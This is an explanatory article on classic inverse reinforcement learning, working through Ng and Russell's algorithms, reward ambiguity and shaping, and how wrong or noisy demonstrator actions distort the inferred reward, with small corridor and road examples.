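# Why classic inverse reinforcement learning is sensitive to noisy demonstrators and rarely visited states

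## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring which goals would account for an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each step the agent takes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total. IRL starts with observed behaviour and searches for the reward function. The observed agent, which may be a person, an animal or another program, is called the demonstrator.

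Russell (1998) posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), he had models of human and animal behaviour in mind. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng gave the problem a full formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Engineers have since used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and to predict taxi routes.

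Ng and Russell's basic formulation assumes that the demonstrator takes the best available action in every state and that the observer knows which action that is. Most real data violate both assumptions, because people make mistakes, recordings end, and some situations are never observed. Working out how much this distorts the inferred reward requires a small amount of mathematics that nearly all of the literature shares.

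### States, actions and values

The standard model of the demonstrator's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has these parts:

- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much;
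- a reward function R(s,a), the score for taking action a in state s.

The model usually also includes a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Some authors also let the reward depend on the next state, but Ng and Russell's depends only on the present state.

For example, a driver at a fork in the road can turn left to a town or right to a quarry. A driver who reaches the town stays there, while one who reaches the quarry can either stay or go back to the fork. Each step in the town earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

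A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Its value function is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Suppose the driver's policy is to turn left at the fork and to go back if they ever reach the quarry. The town is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The fork is one step from the town, so it is worth 9, and the quarry is two steps away, so it is worth 8.1.

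The Q-function gives the value of taking some particular action first and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′), summing over next states s′.

Turning right at the fork has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is 1.71 less than turning left. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest achievable Q-value. The driver's policy meets this condition, so it is optimal.

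Under a weaker test, a policy only has to earn the highest possible return from the starting state. Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a policy can still choose badly in states it never reaches. For example, a driver who would stay in the quarry forever if they ever got there still earns 9 from the fork by turning left, which is the highest possible return from that start.

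Occupancy describes where a policy spends its time. It is the discounted share of time that falls on each state-action pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summing over time steps t.

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) include it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, whereas Skalse leaves it out. For a driver who starts at the fork, the occupancy is 0.1 on turning left, 0.9 on staying in the town and zero on anything at the quarry. Multiplying each share by its reward and adding the results gives 0.9, which is the return, 9, multiplied by 1 − γ. So once the occupancy is fixed, the return is a weighted sum of rewards. This is why so many IRL methods are linear programs, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

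### A complete policy or a handful of trajectories

In the basic IRL problem, the observer knows every part of the MDP except the reward and has a record of the demonstrator's behaviour. That record is either the demonstrator's complete policy, which gives an action for every state, or a finite set of trajectories. Trajectories are sequences of states and actions, so they show actions only in the states the demonstrator visited.

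Papers often switch between policies and trajectories, because the theory is cleaner for policies and the data are nearly always trajectories. Arora and Doshi use the example of a car merging into motorway traffic. Public datasets contain plenty of recorded merges, but none lists what a driver would do in every situation, and their survey describes such a complete policy as usually infeasible to obtain. Two of the three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* take the entire policy as input. The third works from trajectories, which the paper describes as the more realistic case.

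Every trajectory that starts at the fork goes left and then stays in the town, so the data contain nothing about the quarry. If the reward were changed so that each step spent in the quarry earned 0.95, the quarry would be worth 9.5 to a driver who stayed there. Turning right would then be worth 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, still less than the 9 from turning left. This reward fits the trajectories perfectly but does not fit the complete policy, under which the driver leaves the quarry at once.

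Trajectories give only partial evidence of the demonstrator's behaviour, even in the states they visit. If the demonstrator sometimes varies its action in a state, one visit yields only one sample, and the observer has to estimate how likely each action is.

The observer needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward produces its behaviour, which Skalse calls the behavioural model. The classic assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal. Under Boltzmann rationality, a common alternative, the demonstrator can make mistakes, but those that lose more reward are less likely.

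### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a complete and flawless policy does not pin down the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell's 1998 abstract with noticing this already.

The clearest example is a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, including the demonstrator's. The same is true of a reward that has the same value at every step. Rewards under which all policies are equally good are called trivial rewards, and any method that only requires a reward consistent with the data may return one.

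Scaling is another source of ambiguity. Doubling every reward doubles every value and leaves the ranking of actions alone.

Potential shaping is less obvious and does more harm. Attach an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and add to the reward for every move from s to s′ the amount

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel in pairs. After discounting, the γΦ(s′) added when the agent reaches a state offsets the Φ subtracted on the next step. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that additions of this form preserve optimal policies, and that any other addition can change which policies are optimal unless one assumes more about the MDP.

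*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on that paper, gives an example of an addition of the wrong form. Two researchers training a simulated bicycle rewarded it for driving towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. The lecture also notes that shaping lowers the value of every policy in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). The gap in value between a mediocre policy and the best one therefore stays the same, so telling the observer how suboptimal a demonstrator is would not reveal whether the reward had been shaped.

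Here is the driver's reward before and after shaping, with each state's own value (9, 10 and 8.1) as its potential.

| State and action | Original reward | Q-value under original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, turn left | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Fork, turn right | 0 | 7.29 | −1.71 |
| Town, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Quarry, stay | 0 | 7.29 | −0.81 |
| Quarry, go back | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |

Both rewards make the same policy optimal, so we can't tell which one an optimal driver has by watching them on these roads. Under the original reward, the driver wants to be in the town. Under the shaped reward, being in the town is worth nothing, and the driver instead dislikes turning right at the fork and lingering at the quarry.

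The set of all rewards under which the observed policy is optimal is the feasible reward set. One can write it out explicitly. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formula for tasks of fixed length, and its counterpart for endless discounted tasks is

R(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − C(s,a).

Here V can be any set of numbers, one per state, and the V terms amount to potential shaping of the zero reward. The C terms are penalties, which are zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for actions it does not take.

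The driver's reward consists of five numbers, one for each row of the table. The formula also has five adjustable numbers: three unrestricted values of V and two penalties that must not be negative. Perfect knowledge of an optimal policy therefore gives only two inequalities and fixes none of the five numbers.

Authors differ over what "optimal" means in this definition. Kim and colleagues require only that the demonstrator's occupancy earn the highest return from the start. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes in a footnote that several earlier papers use a stricter definition, which assumes the demonstrator's policy is known in every state. The reward that gives 0.95 for sitting in the quarry meets the looser definition but not the stricter one. Kim and colleagues also fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which rules out the zero reward but not the constant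 reward.

More data alone does not fully determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers a demonstrator who randomises by a known rule and takes better actions more often. Its action frequencies are then enough to work out how much worse the other actions are, which determines the penalties, but no amount of data determines the shaping terms. One solution is to assume that the reward depends on the state alone, which under some transition probabilities fixes it up to an added constant. Another is to watch the same demonstrator in a second environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite results that two sufficiently different environments are enough for this kind of demonstrator. Their method chooses which environments to request demonstrations in, and it learned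 equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

### Imitating the demonstrator, or learning what it wants

Whether any of this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for, and people want it for two rather different purposes.

The first is imitation, where the learner will act in the same environment as the demonstrator and should do about as well. Either of the two rewards in the table will then do, since maximising either one sends the learner left. Abbeel and Ng (2004) made this explicit in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. A trivial reward is still useless, because it gives the learner no reason to prefer the demonstrator's policy to any other.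 Ng and Russell dealt with that by choosing the feasible reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes that choice as a heuristic, justified mainly for imitation.

The second purpose is to learn what the demonstrator wants and act on it somewhere else. This is the usual argument for inferring a reward. The simpler alternative, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, imagine a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A policy that copies the expert's turns can fail at an intersection the expert never visited, whereas a robot that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a new route. Arora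 and Doshi likewise argue that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies.

That argument holds for the demonstrator's true reward, but not necessarily for the reward an algorithm picks from the feasible set. The shaping was harmless only for the road layout on which the algorithm inferred the reward. Suppose roadworks swap the two roads, so that left now leads to the quarry and right to the town. Under the original reward, the best plan is to turn right. Under the shaped reward, turning right still gives −1.71, while turning left and coming back gives a total of zero. A learner that maximises the shaped reward will therefore shuttle between the fork and the quarry and never visit the town.

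Skalse also concludes, in general terms, that the ambiguity usually causes no trouble but is too great to guarantee that an inferred reward will transfer to new environments. This ambiguity remains even when the demonstrator is perfect and fully observed. A wrong or missing action adds further error, which may barely affect an imitator but seriously mislead an observer trying to learn what the demonstrator wants.

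## The optimality condition at every state

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the demonstrator's complete policy. In the EPFL lecture course *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Cevher calls this policy "known, supposedly optimal". The reward depends only on the state, so with N states it is a vector R of N numbers. Ng and Russell's theorem, which takes only a few lines to derive, identifies the vectors that make the demonstrator's policy optimal.

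### From the Bellman equations to inequalities

Action names are arbitrary, so we can relabel the actions separately in each state to make a1 the demonstrator's action everywhere. For each action a, let P_a be the N × N matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of moving from s to each state after taking a.

The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the demonstrator goes next. For all states at once, this relation, known as the Bellman equation, is

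V = R + γP_a1 V, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by a demonstrator starting in s, with later visits discounted more. Multiplying each row by 1 − γ gives the occupancy from that starting state.

The policy is optimal exactly when no other action has a higher Q-value than a1 in any state. In that comparison, R(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, and γ multiplies the expected value of the next state on both sides, so both drop out. What remains is

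P_a1 V ≥ P_a V for every other action a,

where the inequality has to hold in each row. Substituting the expression for V gives the theorem:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Each row constrains one state. It compares following the policy throughout with taking action a once in that state and then returning to the policy. Checking single departures is enough because, in an MDP, if no single departure in any state improves on the policy, no combination of departures does either. A reward therefore belongs to the feasible reward set if and only if it satisfies every row. If every row holds strictly, the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one.

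*Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) skips the renaming. It defines P^π as the matrix whose row for each state s comes from the action that policy π takes there, so the condition becomes (P^π − P^a)(I − γP^π)⁻¹R ≥ 0. This form makes it easier to see where a recorded action enters the condition.

With k actions, each state has k − 1 alternatives to the recorded action, so there are N(k − 1) inequalities. A 5 × 5 grid with four directions of movement has 75 of them, for 25 unknown rewards. All are linear in R, so it is easy to check a candidate reward and to search among those that pass. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, places the theorem within inverse optimisation, which infers an objective from decisions that are optimal or nearly optimal under it. The survey's version avoids inverting a matrix by keeping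 the values V as extra unknowns and linking them to the reward with the Bellman equation.

### Where a recorded action enters

P^π appears twice in the condition, and so does every recorded action. In P^π − P^a, the action recorded in state s affects only the k − 1 rows for s, which compare it with the alternatives. In the inverse matrix, which describes where the demonstrator goes later, it affects the constraints for any state from which a single step, followed by the demonstrator's policy, can lead to s.

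In a well-connected environment, the action recorded for a state s can affect the constraints for nearly every state. If the record is wrong about s, the constraints for s favour the wrong action, and the constraints for other states use values computed for a policy the demonstrator doesn't follow.

The observer also needs the matrices P_a for the other actions, because the constraints compare the demonstrator's action with alternatives the demonstrator may never take. *inverse RL* (2026), a post reviewing how much data the problem requires, notes that demonstrations alone would never supply this information, so the observer needs some way of trying the other actions. It summarises a 2019 analysis by Komanduru and Honorio of the case where the observer has only estimates of the transition probabilities. They required the inequalities to hold strictly, which excludes the zero reward. Roughly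 N² log(Nk) samples were then enough for a reward fitted to the estimates to remain a solution under the true probabilities, with high probability. One factor of N comes from estimating the probabilities and the other from inverting the matrix accurately.

### A corridor of three states

A small example has three states in a line, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent can go left or right, but going left in state 1 or right in state 3 leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere, written (0, 0, 1), and the demonstrator always goes right. The observer knows everything except the reward.

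A demonstrator in state 3 stays there forever, so V3 = R3 + 0.9V3, which gives V3 = 10R3. Working backwards from there,

V2 = R2 + 9R3 and V1 = R1 + 0.9R2 + 8.1R3.

The coefficients are the rows of the inverse matrix: (1, 0.9, 8.1), (0, 1, 9) and (0, 0, 10). With three states and two actions, there are 3 × 1 = 3 constraints:

- In state 1, going right leads to state 2 and going left leads back to state 1, so V2 ≥ V1, or 0.1R2 + 0.9R3 ≥ R1.
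- In state 2, the choice is between states 3 and 1, so V3 ≥ V1, or 1.9R3 ≥ R1 + 0.9R2.
- In state 3, it is between states 3 and 2, so V3 ≥ V2, or R3 ≥ R2.

The true reward satisfies all three by a clear margin, as does (0, 0.5, 1). The reward (0.9, 0, 1) only just satisfies them, because staying in state 1 and leaving it are both worth exactly 9. State 1 is nearly as good as state 3 under that reward, but a demonstrator who leaves it gives up only one step's reward and then receives a slightly higher reward forever.

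Constant rewards also satisfy the condition. Each row of P_a1 and P_a contains probabilities that sum to one, so any constant added to every state's reward cancels in the difference P_a1 − P_a.

Adding the first constraint to the third gives the second, so the second rules out no rewards that the other two allow. If state 2 is worth at least as much as state 1, and state 3 at least as much as state 2, then state 3 is worth at least as much as state 1. The second constraint still matters when an algorithm adds up the margins.

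The corridor also shows that a recorded action can affect the constraints at other states. The action at state 3 makes V3 equal to 10R3, and V3 contributes to V2 and V1, so this action affects all three constraints. The action at state 2 also affects all three. The action at state 1 affects only the first two, because a demonstrator who goes right from states 2 and 3 never returns to state 1.

### Choosing one reward with a linear program

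*Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) points out that a linear programming solver given only these constraints, with nothing to maximise, could return R = 0. Strict inequalities would exclude zero, but Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, that vectors arbitrarily close to zero would still qualify. The method therefore also needs a rule for choosing among the reward vectors that satisfy the constraints.

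Ng and Russell used two. The first prefers rewards under which departing from the demonstrator's policy is costly. For each state, they took the margin between the demonstrator's action and the next-best one, then added up the margins over all states. The second prefers simple rewards, and it subtracts a penalty proportional to the L1 norm of R, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. An L1 penalty tends to leave most entries at exactly zero. The resulting program is

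maximise Σ_s min over a ≠ a1 of [(P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁,

subject to (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a ≠ a1, and −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax for every s.

P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s, and λ sets the weight on simplicity. Doubling the reward doubles every margin, so without the bound Rmax the program could increase the sum without limit. The minimum over actions isn't linear, but replacing it with one extra variable per state makes the program linear. These margins are the gaps in Q-value divided by γ, since γ dropped out in the derivation.

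The sum gives every state equal weight, regardless of how often the demonstrator visits it. In the corridor, the margins under the true reward are 0.9 in state 1, 1.9 in state 2 and 1 in state 3, for a total of 3.8. A demonstrator starting in state 1 has an occupancy of 0.10 in state 1, 0.09 in state 2 and 0.81 in state 3. State 2 supplies half of the total, although the demonstrator spends less than a tenth of its discounted time there. If the demonstrator instead starts in state 3, it never visits states 1 and 2. The program is unchanged, so those two states still supply 2.8 of the 3.8.

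For general rewards, the three margins in the corridor add up to

−2R1 − 1.8R2 + 3.8R3.

With no penalty and every reward between −1 and 1, the sum is largest when each reward is at the limit with the same sign as its coefficient. This gives (−1, −1, 1), which satisfies the constraints. The penalty subtracts λ times the absolute value of each reward, so a state has a non-zero reward only if its coefficient is larger than λ in absolute value.

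| Penalty λ | Reward the program returns |
|---|---|
| From 0 to 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) |

For λ between 2 and 3.8, the program recovers the true reward exactly. At λ = 0 it returns (−1, −1, 1), which is the true reward doubled, with 1 then subtracted from every state. Neither step changes which policies are optimal in an endless discounted task. Raising the penalty from zero first makes the answer worse, because the program then returns (−1, 0, 1), which makes state 2 preferable to state 1 even though the demonstrator doesn't care which of the two it is in.

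Exact recovery also depends on luck. A demonstrator whose true reward was (0, 0.5, 1) would still go right in every state, so the program would receive the same input and return the same (0, 0, 1). It recovers the original corridor's reward because that reward happens to be sparse, and the penalty favours sparse rewards. The size of the recovered reward depends on Rmax, so with Rmax set to 100 the program would return (0, 0, 100).

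Ng and Russell noticed that the reward suddenly collapses to zero at high λ. According to Vaidyanath, they recommended setting λ just below that point to get the simplest reward that still carries information. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) derive a formula for this threshold in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. The formula gives 3.8 for the corridor. They suggest finding the threshold in practice by repeatedly halving an interval of candidate values.

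Zhu and colleagues also tried the program on a 16 × 16 grid with five actions (four directions and staying put), where each action had a 10% chance of producing a random move. They gave it the optimal policy for a known reward. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, whereas a random reward would score about 0. The optimal policy computed from the recovered reward matched the demonstrator's action in 94% of states. The constraints guarantee that the demonstrator's policy is also optimal under the recovered reward, so, barring rounding errors, the other 6% must be states where another action ties with the demonstrator's. The constraints permit ties, and the program maximises only the sum of the margins, so its solution can have a zero margin in one state if that allows larger margins elsewhere.

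### Two algorithms for larger problems

A table with one reward per state is impractical when there are millions of states and impossible when the states are continuous. For such cases, Ng and Russell's second algorithm describes the reward with a limited number of features, which are functions φ1, …, φd chosen in advance:

R(s) = α1φ1(s) + … + αdφd(s).

The unknowns are now the d weights α, each between −1 and 1. Values are also linear in these weights. If V_i is the value of the demonstrator's policy when the reward is φi alone, the policy's value under R is α1V_1 + … + αdV_d, so the optimality condition is still a set of linear inequalities.

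A continuous space has infinitely many per-state constraints, so the algorithm imposes them only at a large but finite sample of states. The chosen features may also be unable to express any informative reward that makes the policy optimal, so Ng and Russell stopped requiring the constraints to hold. Instead, they put each margin x through a penalty function p(x), which equals x when x is positive and 2x when it is negative. The algorithm maximises the sum of these penalised margins, again taking the next-best action in each sampled state. A violated constraint counts double but no longer rules out the reward, which Parr describes as a soft penalty.

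If each state in the corridor has its own feature and all three states are sampled, the second algorithm returns (−1, −1, 1), as the linear program does at λ = 0, because that reward gives the largest possible sum of margins without violating any constraint. The two algorithms give different results only when the best reward has to violate a constraint. Later methods with slack variables, which allow constraint violations but penalize them, build on the same idea.

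The third algorithm, which works from trajectories, requires a simulator that can run any policy and a reinforcement learning method that can find an optimal policy for any given reward, but it does not require explicit transition probabilities. It also assumes a single starting state s₀. This assumption loses little generality, because one can add a dummy state that leads to the real starting states with the right probabilities.

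The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's value at s₀ as a function of the weights α, by averaging the discounted features along its trajectories.
2. Do the same for a collection of competing policies, which at first contains a single random policy.
3. Choose the weights that maximise the sum of p(V^π(s₀) − V^πi(s₀)) over the competitors πi, where π is the demonstrator's policy.
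4. Find the optimal policy for the resulting reward, add it to the collection, and repeat until the result is satisfactory.

The comparison uses only values at the starting state. Suppose the demonstrator starts in state 1 of the corridor and the first competitor always goes left. The demonstrator's value is R1 + 0.9R2 + 8.1R3 and the competitor's is 10R1. The difference, −9R1 + 0.9R2 + 8.1R3, is largest at (−1, 1, 1). This solution gives state 2 the same reward as state 3, because the demonstrator passes through state 2 and the competitor never does.

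The next reward depends on how the reinforcement learning step breaks a tie. Under (−1, 1, 1), staying in state 3 is as good as moving back and forth between states 2 and 3. If the algorithm adds the back-and-forth policy to its collection, the next round gives (−1, −1, 1). If it adds the demonstrator's policy, the difference is zero whatever the weights, and the reward doesn't change. Parr describes the trajectory version as "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

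The claim that one wrong or missing action can spoil the inferred reward applies in full only to the first algorithm. That algorithm needs an action for every state, which *inverse RL* compares to questioning the demonstrator once in each state, and it treats each action as a condition the reward must meet. If a recorded action is wrong, the true reward may fail that condition, and the program then cannot return it, even if it meets all the others. If an action is missing, so is a row of P^π, and the inverse matrix cannot be computed until that row is filled in.

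The claim partly applies to the second algorithm. A wrong action in a sampled state lowers the true reward's score but does not exclude that reward. However, the algorithm still weights the sampled states equally and computes values from the complete policy.

The third algorithm has no per-state constraints. A single slip on a trajectory changes only the demonstrator's estimated value at s₀, and the change is small if the slip is rare, happens late or can be recovered from with little loss of reward. Actions in states the demonstrator never reaches have no effect. But the algorithm still relies on the demonstrator being optimal, because it looks for a reward under which the demonstrator outperforms every competing policy. If some competing policy is better, the demonstrator's value minus that policy's value is negative under the true reward, and the penalty function doubles this negative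 difference.

### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small problems with known rewards. In the first, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5 × 5 grid and receives a reward of 1 in the top-right corner. It can move in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. They gave the algorithm the optimal policy and the transition probabilities. The Gradient's article *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces the fitted rewards, which become simpler as λ rises. Shaz-5's public re-implementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, reports a recovered reward close to the true one.

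The second problem was the mountain car, a standard test in which a car must get out of a valley to a goal at the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous, so this problem tested the second algorithm. The true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal. Ng and Russell let the fitted reward depend on position alone, as a weighted sum of 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions. The fitted reward stayed within a thousandth of −2.5065, which matches the flat shape of the true reward before the goal. An almost constant reward would barely distinguish between policies in an endless task, but here the episode stops at the goal, so a constant negative reward favors reaching it quickly. A variant with a discount factor of 0.99 put the goal at the bottom of the valley, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

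The third problem tested the trajectory algorithm on a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1. The agent moves 0.2 in its chosen direction, with random noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate, and receives a reward of 1 in a small square in one corner. Lecture slides titled *1. Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning 2. Apprenticeship* give the details. The features were a 15 × 15 array of bell-shaped functions, and the algorithm used 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps for each policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steps after the thirtieth carry about 4% of the total weight, so cutting the trajectories there loses little.

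The policy that was optimal for the fitted reward disagreed with the truly optimal policy in 3% to 10% of states, but the two did not differ significantly in quality when measured by the true reward. This is a small example of the difference between copying a demonstrator's actions and knowing what the demonstrator wants. Some disagreements have almost no effect on the total reward, either because the agent rarely visits those states or because both actions there are nearly equally good.

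None of these experiments tests a demonstrator who makes mistakes, because their randomness comes from the environment. When the agent on the grid chooses north and slips east, the transition probabilities account for the slip, and the record still contains the correct choice, north. The 16 × 16 grid of Zhu and colleagues has the same limitation.

### What Ng and Russell left open

Ng and Russell named demonstrators' suboptimal actions as an important problem for further research, according to The Gradient. Vaidyanath writes that they also wanted to handle noise in the observer's measurements of the state and in the demonstrator's choice of actions. For behaviour that is far from optimal overall, they suggested looking for "locally consistent" rewards, each explaining the behaviour in one region of the state space.

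Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) took up that last suggestion in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, which allows several reward functions to produce a single trajectory. Their method learns the reward functions and the probabilities of switching between them in any state, including states the demonstrator never visited.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a snake that chases food around a 48 × 48 grid. Only one cell contains food at a time, and when the snake eats it, more appears in a random cell. The snake may therefore move left from a cell on one visit and right on another, depending on where the food is. They write that if one treats the whole record as the work of a single optimal policy, the linear program will probably return the zero reward.

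Their remedy is to cut the record each time the food moves and solve a separate program for each piece. The observer therefore has to know when the goal changed, and in this test Zhu and colleagues supplied the times. Each program imposes constraints only in the states the snake visited during that piece. If an action would certainly take the snake out of those states, the program treats it as running into a wall. If it would do so only some of the time, the program rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Within each piece, the method still assumes that every action is optimal for the current goal, so it can handle a demonstrator that changes goals but not one that makes mistakes.

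## How one wrong action changes the inferred reward

Suppose the record of the corridor shows the demonstrator going left in state 2, although the true reward, (0, 0, 1), makes right the better action. Any of four things could lie behind that entry:

- The demonstrator slipped. It nearly always goes right but went left on this occasion.
- The demonstrator goes left every time, because it wrongly believes that something blocks the way to state 3. This is a consistent bias, and a lack of skill has much the same effect.
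- The demonstrator went right, and the recording equipment registered left.
- The demonstrator went left on purpose, to fetch a key from state 1, and the observer's model has no place for keys.

Researchers call all four of these noise, and all four distort the constraints of Ng and Russell's first algorithm in the same way. They differ in how the rest of the data looks, and therefore in what could correct the distortion.

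Once the observer has watched the demonstrator pass through state 2 several times, a slip there looks like an exception, so slips do most harm in rarely visited states. A biased demonstrator repeats the same error, so more data only makes the observer surer of the wrong constraint. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator one number for precision, meaning how little its choices vary at random. A separate set of numbers describes accuracy, meaning how closely the reward it acts on matches the true one. A demonstrator can be precise but inaccurate, for example by taking the same wrong turn every morning.

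Some recording errors can be detected from the next state. Moves in the corridor are never random, so a record of left in state 2 followed by state 3 must contain an error. If moves were partly random, that record would only be unlikely. Misreading the state can assign a correct action to a state where it may be wrong, and leave the true state with one fewer recorded action. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) corrupt states and actions independently, reasoning that robots usually measure the two with different sensors. They aim to copy a policy, so they don't measure reward recovery. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017), the learner may have only a microphone and must infer states and actions from the loudness of the expert's movements.

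Faulty motors are a borderline case. Arora and Doshi point out that if the expert is a robot with noisy motors, the transition probabilities have to model that noise precisely. Otherwise the observer mistakes motor errors for evidence of the robot's preferences.

The key in state 1 is a different case because the demonstrator acted correctly. Treating that action as noise would discard good evidence, so the fix is to add the key to the model. Similarly, the snake's moves in the previous section contradicted each other only because the record left out where the food was.

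### The corridor with one wrong action

With left recorded in state 2 and right in the other two states, the recorded policy shuttles between states 1 and 2. It never reaches state 3 unless it starts there. The values are

V1 = (R1 + 0.9R2)/0.19, V2 = (R2 + 0.9R1)/0.19 and V3 = 10R3,

where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9², since a demonstrator on this loop returns to each state every second step. The three constraints become:

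- In state 1, V2 ≥ V1, which simplifies to R2 ≥ R1.
- In state 2, V1 ≥ V3, or R1 + 0.9R2 ≥ 1.9R3.
- In state 3, V3 ≥ V2, or 1.9R3 ≥ R2 + 0.9R1.

The true reward satisfies the first and third constraints but violates the second, which would require 0 ≥ 1.9, so one wrong action excludes it. The only rewards that satisfy all three constraints are constant across the states. Combining the constraints at states 2 and 3 gives R1 + 0.9R2 ≥ R2 + 0.9R1, which means R1 ≥ R2. The constraint at state 1 is R2 ≥ R1, so the two rewards are equal. If we write R for both, the other constraints become 1.9R ≥ 1.9R3 and 1.9R3 ≥ 1.9R, so R3 also equals R.

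The recorded actions imply that state 2 is worth at least as much as state 1, state 1 at least as much as state 3, and state 3 at least as much as state 2. These conditions can all hold only if the three values are equal, which requires a constant reward. Every margin is then zero, so with any positive penalty λ the linear program returns (0, 0, 0).

The collapse depends on which state has the error. The results below are what the linear program returns at λ = 0.5, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, when the recorded action is wrong in only one state.

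| State with the wrong action | Constraint the true reward fails | Reward the program returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | (−1, −1, 1) |
| State 1 | 10R1 ≥ R2 + 9R3 | (0.8, −1, 1) |
| State 2 | R1 + 0.9R2 ≥ 1.9R3 | (0, 0, 0) |
| State 3 | R2 ≥ R3 | (−1, 1, 1) |

All three errors exclude the true reward, but only the error in state 2 produces an obviously useless answer, (0, 0, 0). When the error is in state 1, the demonstrator appears to stay there by choice, so the program makes state 1 nearly as rewarding as state 3. An observer could not tell from the result, (0.8, −1, 1), that something has gone wrong. When the error is in state 3, the demonstrator appears to leave the best state and return to it endlessly, so the program assigns states 2 and 3 the same reward.

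### Errors that fit perfectly

So far the reward has depended only on the state, which is why the constraints could clash. There were three unknown rewards and the record demanded a circle. If the reward may depend on the action as well, no clash is possible. Take any record that gives an action for every state, and set

R(s,a) = 0 if a is the recorded action in s, and −1 otherwise.

Following the record earns 0 forever. No policy can earn more, because no reward is positive, and any policy that departs from the record receives a reward of −1 at least once. The recorded policy is therefore the only optimal policy. This holds in any environment, whether or not the record is correct. In the formula for the feasible reward set, this reward has V = 0 everywhere and every penalty C = 1.

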